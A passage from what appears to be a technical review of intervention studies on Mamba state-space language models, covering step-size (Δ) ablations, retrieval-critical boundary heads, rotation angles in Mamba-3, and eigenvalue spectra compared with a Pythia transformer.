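In every row, at least one set still matters without the shared heads, so neither selection rule reliably finds all the important heads. The case for two separate circuits is weaker, because both reduced sets do more damage than random heads only in the last row. At the start of a text in the larger model, nearly all of the high-activation set's effect comes from the 13 heads it shares with the other set.

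Jiang and Zhang also changed Δ in the boundary heads while leaving the rest of each head in place. In both Mamba-2 models this moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats for removing the heads' outputs. Some of this gap is expected, because removing an output also removes everything the head has stored and its direct path. Even the strongest change to Δ removed only the part that depends on the token and kept the learned default. The test therefore shows that the models can do without these heads' special response to boundaries when predicting nearby tokens, but not that they can do without a step size.

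In Mamba-1, setting the step size to zero in the corresponding channels raised the loss at the start of a text by 3.02 nats in the 130-million-parameter model and 1.71 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Removing the channels' outputs raised it by 3.97 and 1.87. But a step size of zero stops a channel from writing anything to its state, a far harsher change than the one made in Mamba-2. Replacing the step size with its median raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39.

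The boundary heads also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in 1,024 tokens of text and counted a success when the model gave the answer a high enough probability. Removing the boundary heads from the larger Mamba-2 reduced its successes from 30 out of 30 to zero, while removing other heads with equally large Δ activations caused no failures. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, removing the boundary channels also reduced successes to zero, but so did removing other channels with large activations. Boundary-specific Δ therefore helps to identify the heads that Mamba-2 needs for retrieval, but this test doesn't show that it does the same for channels in Mamba-1.

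### Rotations in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 adds a rotation angle to the decay, and Liang and Song intervened on both. To test whether oscillation itself matters, they compared Mamba-3 with versions whose state coordinates are also coupled in pairs but decay without oscillating. On parity, the oscillating version had a scaled accuracy of 100 percent and the others about 3 percent, as the theory predicts. On arithmetic without brackets, one of the non-oscillating versions reached 82 percent, compared with 96 for the oscillating one, so some of the benefit there doesn't require oscillation.

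They then altered the angles in two pretrained language models with 1.5 billion parameters, the single-input (SISO) and multi-input (MIMO) versions of Mamba-3, leaving the decay unchanged. For comparison, they also shuffled the decay factors and left the angles alone. The table shows perplexity on books.

| Change | SISO, 2,000 tokens | SISO, 64,000 tokens | MIMO, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
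| None | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Shuffle decay factors | 115 | 125 | 25 |
| Shuffle angles | 50 | 149 | 66 |
| Set angles to zero | 68 | 851 | 309 |
| Reverse angles | 152 | 1,527 | 74 |

The models depend on their learned angles. Setting the angles to zero also made the stored state larger and more closely aligned with new input, which fits Liang and Song's view that rotation limits how much old and new information pile up. In another test, they removed the rotation only for the last 100 tokens of a 64,000-token text. Removing it from the write term multiplied the SISO model's perplexity by 9, and removing it from the read term multiplied it by 12. Removing it from both multiplied perplexity by only 2, which means that much of the damage comes from a mismatch between writing and reading.

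That result is a reason not to conclude that a model needs a component just because removing it after training does damage. Models that Liang and Song trained without rotation from the start remained stable on texts far longer than their training texts. Rotation improved long-text perplexity at both model sizes they trained, but it raised the average score on a set of long-text tasks only in the larger model, from 10.61 to 13.22.

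*Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) gives an example in which the effect of changing one parameter depends on what the other weights have learned. Mamba-3 multiplies the current token's write by a learned weight λ and the previous token's by 1 − λ. Some heads learn a λ near zero, which keeps the current token out of their output. Heads trained with λ fixed at 1/2 compensate by making each token's write and read terms nearly perpendicular, which has much the same effect. Resetting λ to 1/2 after training in the heads that learned a value near zero therefore lets the current token back in, even though heads trained with λ at 1/2 keep it out.

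### Relaxation spectra

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, compares the spread of decay rates in a Mamba with 370 million parameters and a Pythia transformer with 410 million, but does not test interventions. For Mamba, the study reports three spectra: the rates fixed by A, the same rates multiplied by each token's Δ, and the rates λ = −ln|ζ|, where ζ are the eigenvalues of a whole block's Jacobian. Only the Jacobian rates exist for both architectures. At slow rates, the density of eigenvalues follows a power law λ^β, with β about −0.17 in Mamba and −0.1 in Pythia. Chae interprets the similarity as a shared tendency towards long memory.

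The eigenvalues can't support a claim about memory across a text. A block's output at one token never depends on later tokens, so the Jacobian is triangular. Chae shows that its eigenvalues therefore depend only on each token's effect on its own output, not on the entries that carry information between tokens. The rates describe decay per block, not per token. The similarity between the two architectures may also simply come from their residual streams, which tend to keep eigenvalues near 1.

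Two intervention studies support a causal role for slow decay in Mamba-1's recurrence, though only for recall tasks. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that recall of the first item in lists of 16 and 32 items dropped substantially after the researchers intervened on channels they had identified as long-term memory. In the 2025 knockout study, cutting slow channels did nearly as much damage as cutting all of them.

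### Whether the findings on Δ conflict

Most results on Δ are compatible because the researchers measured different outcomes. Δ sets how much of a token a channel stores, while B sets how the channel divides it among its modes. A model can therefore fail to retrieve a phone number because Δ is too small, even if Δ has almost no effect on which modes carry the output. Roy and colleagues also examined whether average step sizes reveal a label that people assigned to the market.

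The results from Mamba-2 are harder to reconcile. Yarden and colleagues could switch retrieval on and off by changing the step size, Δ, of about ten tokens, while Jiang and Zhang changed Δ in heads that retrieval needs and barely affected the loss. The studies changed Δ for different tokens, in different heads and by different amounts, and Jiang and Zhang measured the effect on nearby predictions, not on retrieval. Changing only Δ in the boundary heads during the hidden-fact test would show whether the results really conflict.

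Researchers can predict the effects of some interventions more precisely than others. With Bhattacharya's formula, they can calculate the size of an effect in advance, but only for one layer's output in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba. When they change Δ in large Mamba-2 models or rotation in Mamba-3, they can predict the direction of some effects on the model's answers but not their size. Mohan and colleagues also raised perplexity on questions about capitals from 40 to 231 by disrupting what they call delta-sensitive subspaces, but this didn't isolate the effect of Δ.
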